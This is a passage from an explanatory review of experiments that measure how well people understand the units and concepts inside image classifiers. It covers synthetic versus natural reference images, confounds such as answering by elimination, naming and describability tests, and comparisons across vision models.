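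Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, because the study's two first authors, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of the earlier laboratory experiment online, photographs again did better than synthetic images, so the move to the internet doesn't explain why photographs lost their lead. A more likely reason is that the surroundings in a photograph help people choose between two different scenes, but not between two query images of the same scene.

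### A better synthetic image

Both studies used the feature visualization method from the 2017 article, so their results might not apply to a better method. In more recent networks, the 2017 method tends to produce images full of fine texture that people can't interpret. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy called MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*.

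Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of real photographs and optimises only the phases. The finished image therefore has no more fine ripple than a typical photograph. Fixing the magnitudes does little to hinder recognition, because people recognise objects mainly from phase.

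Fel and colleagues adapted the task with the covered squares to test whether the new images help people. They recruited 191 people online, left out 17 who scored significantly below chance, and analysed the responses of the other 174. Each participant saw MACO images, MACO images with the less important areas faded out, images from the older method, or no reference images. The 57 trials covered 19 classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", in each of three networks. Two were convolutional (VGG16 and ResNet50) and the third was a vision transformer. All the units were in the output layer, where each unit stands for one class.

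The study reports its results as differences in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so 60% correct corresponds to odds of 1.5. Compared with no reference images, plain MACO images raised the log-odds by 0.92, which multiplies the odds by e^0.92, or about 2.5. For example, someone who would be right 60% of the time without reference images would be right about 79% of the time with them. The faded version raised the log-odds by 0.69, which would take the same person to about 75%. The two versions did not differ significantly. Both did better than the older method, which was not significantly better than showing no images.

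This is good evidence that the way researchers make synthetic images matters. It is weaker evidence that MACO helps people understand units in general, because an output unit's concept is easy to recognise. A participant who recognises a peacock in the synthetic images only has to see which square hides more of the peacock. Units in middle layers respond to patterns that may have no everyday name. The study also had no condition with photographs, so it can't show whether MACO images are better than natural examples.

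Participants found the task harder for the vision transformer than for the two convolutional networks. That comparison included people who saw no reference images, so the difference may be partly due to harder query images, not only less helpful visualizations.

A pilot with 42 people shows how much these scores depend on how the test is designed. Fel and colleagues placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had, and people without any references were right 83% of the time. The less harmful square had often landed on the background, which made the answer easy to guess. For the main study, Fel and colleagues put that square on a different object or on another part of the same object.

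### How synthetic images can mislead

A clearer synthetic image may still give a false impression of how the unit behaves. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by altering networks so that the visualizations had nothing to do with how the units responded to photographs. In one demonstration, they started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They then added a small classifier whose output z is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and connected it to three new units:

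B = max(0, D − kz)

C = max(0, F + kz − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. When the input is a photograph, z is 1, so B is zero and C equals F. Unit A then responds to feathers. When the input is a synthetic image, z is 0, so C is zero and B equals D. A feature visualization of A will therefore show a donut, although no photograph of a donut activates A.

The classifier could tell photographs from synthetic images 99.5% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues used this method on every output unit of InceptionV1, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used a second method, which needs no classifier, to make all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

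Few people will ever examine a network sabotaged like this, so the researchers also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They made ten synthetic images for each of ten classes and compared the network's activations for these images with its activations for photographs, layer by layer. If a synthetic image of a cat is a good guide to how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for synthetic images and photographs of the same class were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

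Geirhos and colleagues suggest this may be why people learn more from photographs. Their explanation is plausible but tentative, because they examined visualizations of output units, while Borowski and colleagues tested units in the middle of the network.

They also proved that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from extreme images alone. Imagine that a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and that you know only which image gives 0 and which gives 10. Some possible unit with the same two extreme images gives your next photograph nearly 10, and another gives it nearly 0. Without further knowledge, the best guarantee comes from always guessing 5, which can be wrong by as much as 5. In general, for a unit f and any method of prediction, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the largest error is at least

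(f_max − f_min) / 2

No method can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a unit's response to a new image will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. The proof covers neural networks and several much simpler families of functions. Reliable prediction was possible only for extremely simple functions, such as a linear function of a single number.

The argument also applies to natural examples. They pass the layer-by-layer comparison automatically because they are photographs, but two units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and still respond differently to everything else. "Striped cats" and "striped things" from the previous section are an example.

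Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why the proof is consistent with the experiments, in which people predicted activations well above chance. First, the query images in the forced-choice task came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, which makes the task easier than it would be with arbitrary photographs. Second, the proof rules out a guarantee of success, but people can still succeed in particular cases. They assume, for example, that a unit whose synthetic image shows stripes will respond to striped objects, and they do well on units for which such assumptions are right. Other possible units could have the same pictures but violate these assumptions, and people would do worse than chance on them because they can't tell the difference from the pictures.

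The proof can't settle how often ordinary training produces the misleading cases, and the question remains open. The human experiments are some of the best evidence available, and they suggest that people's assumptions suit many of the units in InceptionV1. In the experiment with covered squares, people scored clearly below chance on only one unit. Geirhos and colleagues also found a hint that people do better on units for which the optimisation follows a straighter path, as they should if simpler functions are easier to understand. Across 84 units, larger early turns in the path went with lower human scores (a moderate correlation of −0.36), but the correlation weakened when they included the later steps.

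### Answering by elimination

People can also score above chance by elimination. Suppose the least activating reference images show corn, and so does one of the query images. The participant can choose the other query image without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues use a trial like this to illustrate the flaw, which is probably the most serious one in the forced-choice design.

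The least activating images can easily share a theme. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the step that sets negative values to zero, so their least activating photographs were ones that strongly lowered a unit's summed input, not just ones that failed to activate it.

To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues ran a control on two of the nine models from a larger forced-choice study that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel published in 2023. They kept the least activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around the 25,000th of 50,000. If the test measured only understanding, participants should then have scored 50%.

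| Model | Participants | Trials | Correct with uninformative references | 95% interval | Correct in the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% | 80% |

Both scores are significantly above 50%. Elimination can't explain all of the original results, since 60% is far below 83%. But it helped more with one model than with the other, so comparing their scores directly is unfair. ResNet-50 scored three points higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 study, but it is 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. Subtracting the baselines is only a rough correction, because someone who already understands the concept doesn't need to eliminate anything.

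A person who has learned only that a unit doesn't respond to corn does, in a sense, know something about the unit, but couldn't name the concept it responds to or point to that concept in a new image.

The control without references in the first experiment could not have revealed the problem, because it removed both sets of reference images at once. The 92% score came from a layout that let people answer by elimination, and three participants told the experimenters that the least activating images had been important to their decisions. Colin and colleagues did not run their control on InceptionV1, so it's unclear how much of the 92% score depended on elimination. The condition with a single strongly activating photograph is safer evidence, because it had no least activating references to match against, and people still scored 73%. The task with covered squares avoids the problem in the same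 way, and reference images helped much less there.

### Extreme query images

The choice of query images also made the first task easy. Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by activation for each unit. With nine reference images on each side, the correct answer ranked roughly 100th and the wrong answer came from the bottom 20. Photographs so far apart usually differ in many ways, so people can often choose correctly with a vague or mistaken idea of the concept. For example, people who think that the stripes unit responds to "zebras", "animals" or "grassland" will all correctly choose a zebra over a lake.

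The test is therefore poor at detecting the overly narrow concepts that the Bayesian theory predicts. Someone who thinks the unit responds to striped cats and someone who thinks it responds to anything striped will both choose a striped cat over a lake. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to offer a choice such as a striped sofa or a plain cat.

Borowski and colleagues chose extreme images to measure the best performance that people could achieve. They warn that the results may not hold for less extreme images, which they left to future work.

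The experiment with covered squares offers some evidence about what would happen. For each pair of query images, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the relative difference in activation:

(a_high − a_low) / a_original

Here a_original is the activation for the uncovered photograph, and the other two are the activations for its covered copies. This difference varied widely, even though every original photograph activated its unit strongly. People tended to do better when the difference was larger, although the trend was clearer in one of the two network branches tested. This is only a correlation, and pairs with a large difference may also come from units with clearer concepts. Still, it fits the expectation that accuracy falls as the two images' activations become more similar.

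Besides lowering the activation gap, an experimenter can make the choice harder by picking a wrong answer that looks like the right one. Laina and colleagues used such "hard negatives" to test whether people understood groups of images that a network had formed.

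## Experiments that ask people to name a concept

A participant can correctly pick the image of a striped shirt rather than the one of a lake without explaining why. They may think the unit responds to stripes, zebras or clothes. If they describe the concept in their own words, the experimenter finds out which.

Researchers collected such descriptions years before the forced-choice task. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, a study of networks trained to recognise places. They took the images that activated each unit most strongly and asked workers on Mechanical Turk to name, in their own words, what the images had in common and to mark any that didn't fit.

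A name can fit a unit's example images without describing what the unit responds to. If a unit's natural examples are mostly zebras, nearly everyone will write "zebra", even if the unit responds to stripes. Agreement among participants is weak evidence that the name is right, because they all saw the same misleading photographs. Having them mark the images that don't fit the name is also a weak check, because it only compares the name with the images that suggested it.

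### Five people naming the same heatmaps

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, examined how far people agree. Their network recognised 200 species of bird, and the study covered 12 of them. The layer they wanted to explain had 4,096 features, too many to name, so for each species they trained a small extra network that reproduced the species' score from five features with almost no change in accuracy. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of features that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species and drew a heatmap of each feature. This gave about 1,500 heatmaps for 691 photographs.

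Five annotators saw all the heatmaps for a species together, without being told which feature each came from. They sorted the heatmaps into groups, gave the groups names such as "wing" or "throat", and left out any that made no sense to them. For most species, they left roughly 20% to 40% unnamed. Usually either all five people named a heatmap or none did, so whether it got a name depended more on the heatmap than on the annotator. Some unnamed heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background, which Hamidi-Haines and colleagues regard as a possible warning sign about the classifier.

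The researchers measured agreement by matching each annotator's groups one-to-one with another annotator's, choosing the matches that covered the most heatmaps. On average, 78% of the heatmaps that both people had named fell into matching groups. The figure rose to 91% when one person's group could match several of the other's.

People agreed less on the names. Names in the matched groups meant the same thing for only 57% of the heatmaps, even though the researchers counted "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. Most of the other names overlapped, as "open wing" and "wing" do, and counting these raised the figure to 98%. People can evidently see the same pattern but name it differently, so comparing names alone would have understated their agreement.

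The 78% is hard to interpret without a chance level. If two people each sort the same heatmaps into two groups at random, the better of the two ways to match their groups will always cover at least half of the heatmaps. The names also fitted the network's features poorly, since on average only about half of a feature's named heatmaps had its most common name. An annotator could therefore name every heatmap sensibly without describing any single feature. The study also didn't test whether the names would help anyone predict how the network responds to a new photograph.

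### Turning a description into a test

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, scored descriptions by how useful they are to someone else. They studied groups of images from two methods that train a network without labels. SeLa sorts images into 3,000 groups during training. MoCo only learns to represent each image as a list of numbers, so the researchers used a standard clustering algorithm to form 3,000 groups from these lists. Newer networks have replaced both, but the test doesn't depend on the network. It would also work for a single unit if all the images that activate the unit above some threshold counted as its group.

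In a learnability trial, the participant sees ten reference images drawn at random from a group, along with two new query images. One query image belongs to the group and the other doesn't, and the participant has to choose the one that does. The learnability of a group X is

C(X) = E[z = h(R, x_z, x_{1−z})]

Here R is the set of ten reference images, x_0 is the query image from the group, and x_1 is the one from outside it. A coin flip, z, is either 0 or 1 and determines which query image appears first. The participant's answer, h, is a guess at z. The expression in brackets equals 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over many trials. C(X) is therefore the share of correct answers, and random guessing would give 50%.

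Describability uses the same query images, but a short description D replaces the ten reference images:

C(X, D) = E[z = h(D, x_z, x_{1−z})]

However fluent a description is, it scores well in this test only if it helps people choose correctly. A low score can mean either that the images have no common theme or that the description missed it. Checking whether people can learn the group from examples helps to separate these explanations, because if they can, the images must share some theme that people can see.

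The design also avoids two problems with the earlier forced-choice task. The reference images really are random draws from the group, and there are no least activating images that would let people answer by elimination.

Laina and colleagues recruited 25,829 participants through Mechanical Turk. They created 20 trials for each group and gave each trial to three people. Participants could do only one description trial per group per day, since they might otherwise have learned the group from the query images.

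Ordinary ImageNet classes served as a check on the method. For 20 of these classes, people chose correctly 99.0% of the time with examples and 95.6% with only the class name. Some names may have misled them, such as "admiral" and "monarch", which are both butterflies.

The researchers then sorted the machine-made groups by purity, which measures how far the images in a group share one ImageNet label:

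purity = 1 − H / log 1000

H is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how widely they are spread. It is zero if every image has the same label, which gives a purity of 1, and it is largest if the images are spread evenly over all 1,000 labels, which gives a purity of 0. The table shows the results for SeLa, with ten groups in each row.

| Purity | Ten examples, random distractor | Ten examples, similar distractor | Written description, random distractor |
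|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 95.3% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 94.3% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 97.0% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 95.8% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8% | 63.8% | 99.0% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% |

With a random distractor, people did very well on all but the least pure groups. They could learn many groups that matched no ImageNet class, such as a group of baby pictures whose most common label was "bassinet".

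A similar distractor came from the group whose average activations were closest to those of the group being tested. For groups with a purity of 0.8 to 0.9, this reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 63.8%, mainly because the networks had sorted photographs with 1,000 labels into 3,000 groups and so often split one concept into several. Knowing that a group consists of snow leopards doesn't help if both query images show snow leopards. Some splits were visible, such as portraits of snow leopards against full-body views, or indoor volleyball against beach volleyball, but others may have followed no rule that a person could see.

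Laina and colleagues therefore warn against judging a group only by its score with similar distractors, since people may understand a group and still be unable to tell it from a near-duplicate. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to understand the network. Most people would call several of these groups "snow leopard", but that name doesn't explain why the network put a photograph in one rather than another.

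More surprisingly, for the least pure groups (top row), a written description led to 84.2% correct answers and ten examples to only 71.8%. Many of these groups consist of blurry or grainy photographs. Someone who sees ten blurry pictures of different things will probably look for a common object and not find one. With a description such as "low quality photo", they know to look for poor image quality instead.

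But for the least pure MoCo groups, people scored lower with a description (78.3%) than with examples (89.8%). Each figure covers only ten groups, so a few unusual groups or badly chosen descriptions could account for much of the difference. A description can help people notice a property they would otherwise overlook, but it can also omit something they would have noticed for themselves.

The researchers also produced descriptions automatically by captioning every image and choosing the caption most like the others in its group and least like those in other groups. People did almost as well with these captions as with the manually written descriptions, scoring between 78.7% and 98.2% for SeLa. However, 27 SeLa groups got the same caption, "biological species perched on a branch". That may be enough to reject a picture of a bus, but it can't distinguish the 27 groups from one another. A high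 describability score therefore doesn't guarantee that the description is specific.

### Naming a change

In all these studies, people have to work out what a set of different pictures has in common. *Explaining in Style* (2021) instead shows a concept by changing it within a picture. Its method, StylEx, trains an image generator to preserve the details that affect a particular classifier. It then adjusts the generator's internal controls one at a time and keeps those that most change the classifier's output. One control, for example, puts glasses on a face. Viewers see the change as a short animation. The rest of the face stays much the same, so they have fewer possible explanations to consider.

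The researchers tested StylEx on small classifiers, including ones for a person's apparent age or gender, cats versus dogs, and sick versus healthy leaves. They compared it with an earlier method that chose controls from an ordinary generator that had not been trained with the classifier.

One group of participants saw two animations of the same control, then chose which of two other animations also showed that control. Chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy ranged from 92% (leaves) to 98% (apparent age) with StylEx, and from 65% to 91% with the baseline.

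A different group watched four animations of one control and described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the control that most affected the age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses". All the descriptions shared at least one word for every StylEx control except one, but for fewer than half of the baseline controls. The researchers used only the face classifiers and the cat-and-dog classifier for this test because faces and pets are more familiar to laypeople, who would be more likely to describe a change in similar words.

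People can score well on these tests even when the changes they recognise have little effect on the model's decisions. For the leaf classifier, people recognised the changes about equally well with both methods (92% for StylEx and 91% for the baseline). But when the researchers changed up to ten attributes at once, the StylEx attributes reversed the classifier's decision for 91.2% of images and the baseline attributes for only 14.6%.

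Even when a control affects the classifier's output, the name people give it may not identify the cause. Suppose a control adds glasses and also slightly alters the skin around the eyes. People asked for the most prominent change will write "glasses", whichever change affects the output.

### Performance, agreement and ratings

More recent studies combine several kinds of measures. Performance measures count correct answers. Agreement measures compare what different people write about the same concept. Ratings record how clear people find a concept, so they have no correct answer.

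De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, used two performance tests and a naming test. They had built a network that classifies images using a small set of concepts learned without labels, and they compared it with BotCL, an older network of this kind. Seventy-two people with varying levels of expertise each answered 18 questions, nine about each network.

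In the intruder test, participants looked for the one image out of five that didn't belong to a concept. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. In the completion test, they saw four images of a concept and chose another to complete the set. Compared with BotCL, the new network's concepts improved accuracy by up to 25% in the intruder test and up to 64% in the completion test. These are the largest gains, so the typical gain is unclear.

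A participant can find the intruder without knowing the concept. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, the intruder is the only bird among the five images and also the only animal with a black coat. A participant who noticed either difference would pick the correct image, but the two differences would suggest different names for the concept.

In the naming test, participants described a set of images in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". A language model converted the answers into lists of numbers, so that names with similar meanings had similar numbers. Names for the new network's concepts were more alike than names for BotCL's, by up to 0.35. This result measures agreement and has the same weakness as the agreement about zebras, because nobody checked the names against how the network responds to other images.

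Agreement can also be high because people use the same vague word for everything. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by also comparing descriptions of different concepts, which should be less similar. Colin and colleagues make a related comparison when they score free-text descriptions. In the *ConEx* study, 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five. All five came from the same class, so recognising the class didn't help. The concepts were extracted from ResNet-50, an older image classifier, using ConEx, MCD (from 2023) and ACE, the method from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*.

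| Measure | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (chance: 20%) | 58% | 34% | 72% |
| Concepts counted as recognisable | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

People described the same concept more similarly with MCD than with ACE, and almost as similarly as with ConEx. But people who used MCD also described different concepts in similar terms. The gap between same-concept and different-concept similarity is only 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD, compared with 0.24 for ConEx. MCD also did much worse than ACE on correct matches, although more of its concepts counted as recognisable, a difference that could be due to chance. Concepts can evidently look meaningful even when people struggle to tell them apart.

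ConEx has an advantage in any test that involves words, because its concepts start out as words and should be easy for people to describe. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak" for a green heron, and another model finds them in photographs. Elisha and colleagues then look for a matching direction in the classifier's activity. But the method can't discover a pattern that the classifier uses if the language model didn't list it, and a naming test wouldn't reveal the omission.

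*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and draws heatmaps that show exactly how much each pixel contributes to a feature. Thirty-eight volunteers looked at sets of ten strongly activating images and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent each concept was. The sets covered 200 features and, as a baseline, 60 of the network's ordinary channels. The volunteers rated the features as much more interpretable than the channels.

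For each feature, some volunteers saw the ten images with heatmaps and others saw them without. Heatmaps helped most with features from an early layer, raising the average rating by about half a point. This may be because early features respond to things like small curves, which are hard to spot in a photograph of something else. The average rating for upward-facing curves rose by 2.5 points.

However, the researchers made this comparison for features that had an average rating of 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Only about four people rated each version, so some features will have scored that low because they happened to get strict raters. Their ratings would tend to rise with new raters even if the heatmaps did nothing. The half-point gain is therefore probably larger than the heatmaps' real effect.

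Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also compared the ratings of late-layer features with a computed score of how similar the highlighted parts of the images are. The correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers and above 0.7 for 20 of them. This suggests the volunteers gave high ratings largely when the highlighted parts looked alike. Knowing that the parts look alike is useful, but a volunteer who thought a stripe detector was a zebra detector could give it a 5 as easily as one who understood it.

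Ratings and performance sometimes agree. When Laina and colleagues asked people to rate the study's automatic captions from 1 to 5, the ratings followed much the same trend as the describability scores. But people rated some captions low even when the group was highly coherent, because the captioning system had not identified the exact kind of animal or object.

### Concepts that people recognise but cannot name

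The instructions for the FaCT study included an example of a concept that is visually clear but hard to put into words, which volunteers were supposed to count as interpretable. Laina and colleagues found similar cases among their groups. The images in one group seemed to share a felt-like material, and those in another a black circle. People might easily recognise either pattern in a new image, but they wouldn't mention it first when describing the photographs.

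Automatic descriptions failed on both groups. The captioning system called the first "tennis ball" and the second "cup of coffee", naming the most prominent object in each. Laina and colleagues blame the training data, in which people mostly describe objects and rarely textures or patterns. The FaCT researchers had a similar problem with an automatic labelling method, which labelled a feature "flexible" that they describe as responding to limbs.

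The gap between learnability and describability roughly measures what a description leaves out. For most of the groups Laina and colleagues tested, it was only a few points, so a short description was almost as good as ten examples. The largest gap in favour of examples was 11.5 points, for the least pure MoCo groups. However, the groups consisted of whole photographs, and random distractors made the choice easy. The gap may well be wider for units that respond to a texture or a line at a particular angle, since most people have few words for such things.

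A failure to name a concept is hard to interpret. Someone who writes "no pattern" may have seen nothing in common between the pictures, or may have seen it but found no word for it. An experimenter can tell these apart by asking the same person to pick out new examples. If the person does give a name, the experimenter can check it by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the pictures and testing whether it helps them choose between pictures such as a zebra without stripes and a striped sofa.

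## Comparing how well people understand the features of different models

Image classifiers have become much more accurate since InceptionV1, the network used in most of the early experiments, and they might also have become easier to explain. Networks trained on more photographs tend to make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on patterns that people recognise. Larger networks also have more units, which should reduce superposition and leave fewer polysemantic units. Researchers can check whether newer networks are easier to explain by giving people the same test on several networks.

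### Nine models, one test

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models using the forced-choice task of Borowski and colleagues. The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two were trained on 400 million captioned pictures. All nine date from 2022 or earlier.

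The researchers picked about 84 units at random from each model, 767 in all, and recruited more than 1,900 lay participants on Mechanical Turk. They collected over 130,000 answers and kept the 76,000 that passed their checks for carelessness. About 30 people judged each unit. The query images again came from the extremes of each unit's activation range, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

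With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, whichever model the units came from. Few of the differences between models were significant, and people scored slightly lower on units from the newer designs (ConvNeXt and the vision transformer) than on units from InceptionV1. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and showed no relationship with how well people understood their units. With synthetic images, people did worse on every model tested and tended to score lower on the more accurate models.

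Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The study is therefore good evidence that scale brought no large improvement, but weak evidence about which of two similar models is easier to understand. The later control experiment on elimination found that uninformative references helped people more with one model than with another, which is another reason to ignore small differences between models.

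The 80% accuracy also depended on using extreme query images. The researchers repeated the test with less extreme ones for two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned pictures. When the strongly activating query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell close to 50% with synthetic images. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, but the researchers did not test synthetic images at those levels. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so people evidently understood a unit's strongest responses much better than its other responses.

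The Bayesian theory of concept learning would predict this if people infer too narrow a concept from the strongest examples. However, the harder images might also have been less clear examples of the right concept. People did not reliably understand the same units well in both tests, so a high score on the easy test's extreme images is a poor guide to which units people really understand.

### Features instead of single units

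If superposition is common, comparing single units may be misleading, since a model could seem hard to understand only because its concepts are spread over many units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better with features from a learned dictionary, a set of directions in the model's activity, than with single units.

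They used CRAFT, the method from the astronaut example, not a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a table A of activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each column of D lists how strongly each unit takes part in one feature. Each row of Z lists how strongly the features are present in one image. No entry in either table can be negative, so features can only add to one another.

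The researchers took 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16, two older convolutional networks. For each unit, they used CRAFT to find ten features in the 300 photographs that activated it most, and kept the feature that was most often the strongest. Participants then did the forced-choice task with either the units or the matching features. The study recruited 481 people online, and the main results cover the 392 who met its requirements.

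| Model and test | Single units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, elimination made harder | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, elimination made harder | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with features than with units in all three experiments. In the second and third, the researchers chose the least activating reference images from the same or related categories as the most activating ones. If the unit's natural examples showed monkeys, the least activating images might show monkeys too, so participants could not answer simply by sorting animals from objects. People could still solve some trials by category alone, but the advantage of features over units in ResNet-50 grew from about 5 points to 9, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain it.

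ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly in how well people understood their units, but ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher when people were tested on features. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition, because ResNet-50's features were spread over more units. If they are right, the nine-model comparison may have underestimated how understandable some of the newer models are.

The researchers built a small dictionary around each unit and tested only its dominant feature. The experiment therefore shows that there is often a clearer pattern close to a confusing unit, but not that most features in a dictionary covering the whole layer would be clear.

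### Pointing and describing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues compared features from six vision transformers and replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. Two models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers use as a starting point for many systems. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All four are about the same size as ViT-B.

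The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model. They then took one photograph for each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each photograph. Some features came up repeatedly, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. Testing many features with few answers each gives a steadier average for a model but provides little information about any single feature.

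After quality checks, the analysis covered 377 lay participants and about 13,400 responses. In the pointing task, participants studied the synthetic image, natural examples and heatmaps for a feature, then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The researchers scored each click using the new photograph's heatmap, which participants did not see.

Let p be the share of the photograph's pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the value at the click, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score s is

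s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose the feature responds to stripes and the new photograph shows a striped deckchair on a beach. The chair is small, so 70% of the pixels have values no higher than average and p_μ is 0.70. Someone who clicks near the middle of the fabric, on a pixel whose value is at least as high as those of 91% of the others, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. Someone who clicks on the sand, where p is 0.35, scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

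The researchers treat 0.5, the score for clicking a pixel of average value, as chance, but random clicks would not necessarily average 0.5. In the deckchair example, 70% of random clicks would land on pixels below the average value and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30% would score 0.75 on average, for an overall average of 0.40. Random clicks therefore score lower on features concentrated in a small area than on spread-out ones, which puts models with concentrated features at a slight disadvantage.

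A more serious problem is that the study had no group who pointed without seeing an explanation. Many people would click on the deckchair anyway because it is the most obvious thing on the beach. The instructions warned participants that the feature might not be part of the main object, but we still can't tell from the scores how much the explanations helped.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated two scores:

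- **Plausibility** measures how well the description fits the pictures. The researchers cropped each of the nine natural examples around the point where the feature was most active. CLIP converted the crops and the description into lists of numbers, and the score is their average similarity. The average for descriptions paired with crops of a different feature was 0.19, which serves as the chance level.
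- **Agreement** measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. If three people write "stripes", "striped pattern" and "zebra", and the three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 (invented numbers), agreement is 0.5.

The plausibility score can reveal some mistakes that all participants make. If they all write "zebra" for the stripes feature, the score should be lower when some of the nine crops show deckchairs, but not when all nine show zebras.

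### How the six models compared

The table gives the median for each model, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Learned from | Pointing (chance: 50) | Plausibility (chance: 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
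| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood ViT-B's features better than those of all four foundation models on all three measures. On the pointing task, they did as well or slightly better with the smaller ViT-S than with the best foundation models. The models ranked similarly on the pointing and describing tasks, with correlations of 0.84 between pointing and plausibility and 0.82 between pointing and agreement, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one task.

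Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last in pointing and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Their confidence differed by at most 0.3 points between models on a five-point scale, so they felt they understood DINOv2 about as well as the other models, even though they understood it worse than ViT-B.

The nine-model study found a similar problem with synthetic images. Confident answers were more often correct than unconfident ones for almost every model when the references were photographs, but for at most two models when they were synthetic images. How well confidence predicts correctness therefore seems to depend on the kind of explanation.

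### Possible biases in the comparison

ImageNet may have given the two supervised models an advantage. The researchers chose features that mattered for sorting ImageNet photographs into ImageNet classes, and ViT-S and ViT-B had been trained on labels of this kind. Such labels mostly name objects, which are easy to point to and describe. A foundation model may represent lighting, layout or the relations between objects just as clearly, but these features would be harder to locate with one click. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with other photographs and tasks to rule out such an advantage.

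The pointing scores also depend on how accurate the heatmaps are. The researchers made the heatmaps with RISE, one of the methods that hide parts of the image. As a check, they also scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

| Model | Pointing, scored with RISE | Pointing, scored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
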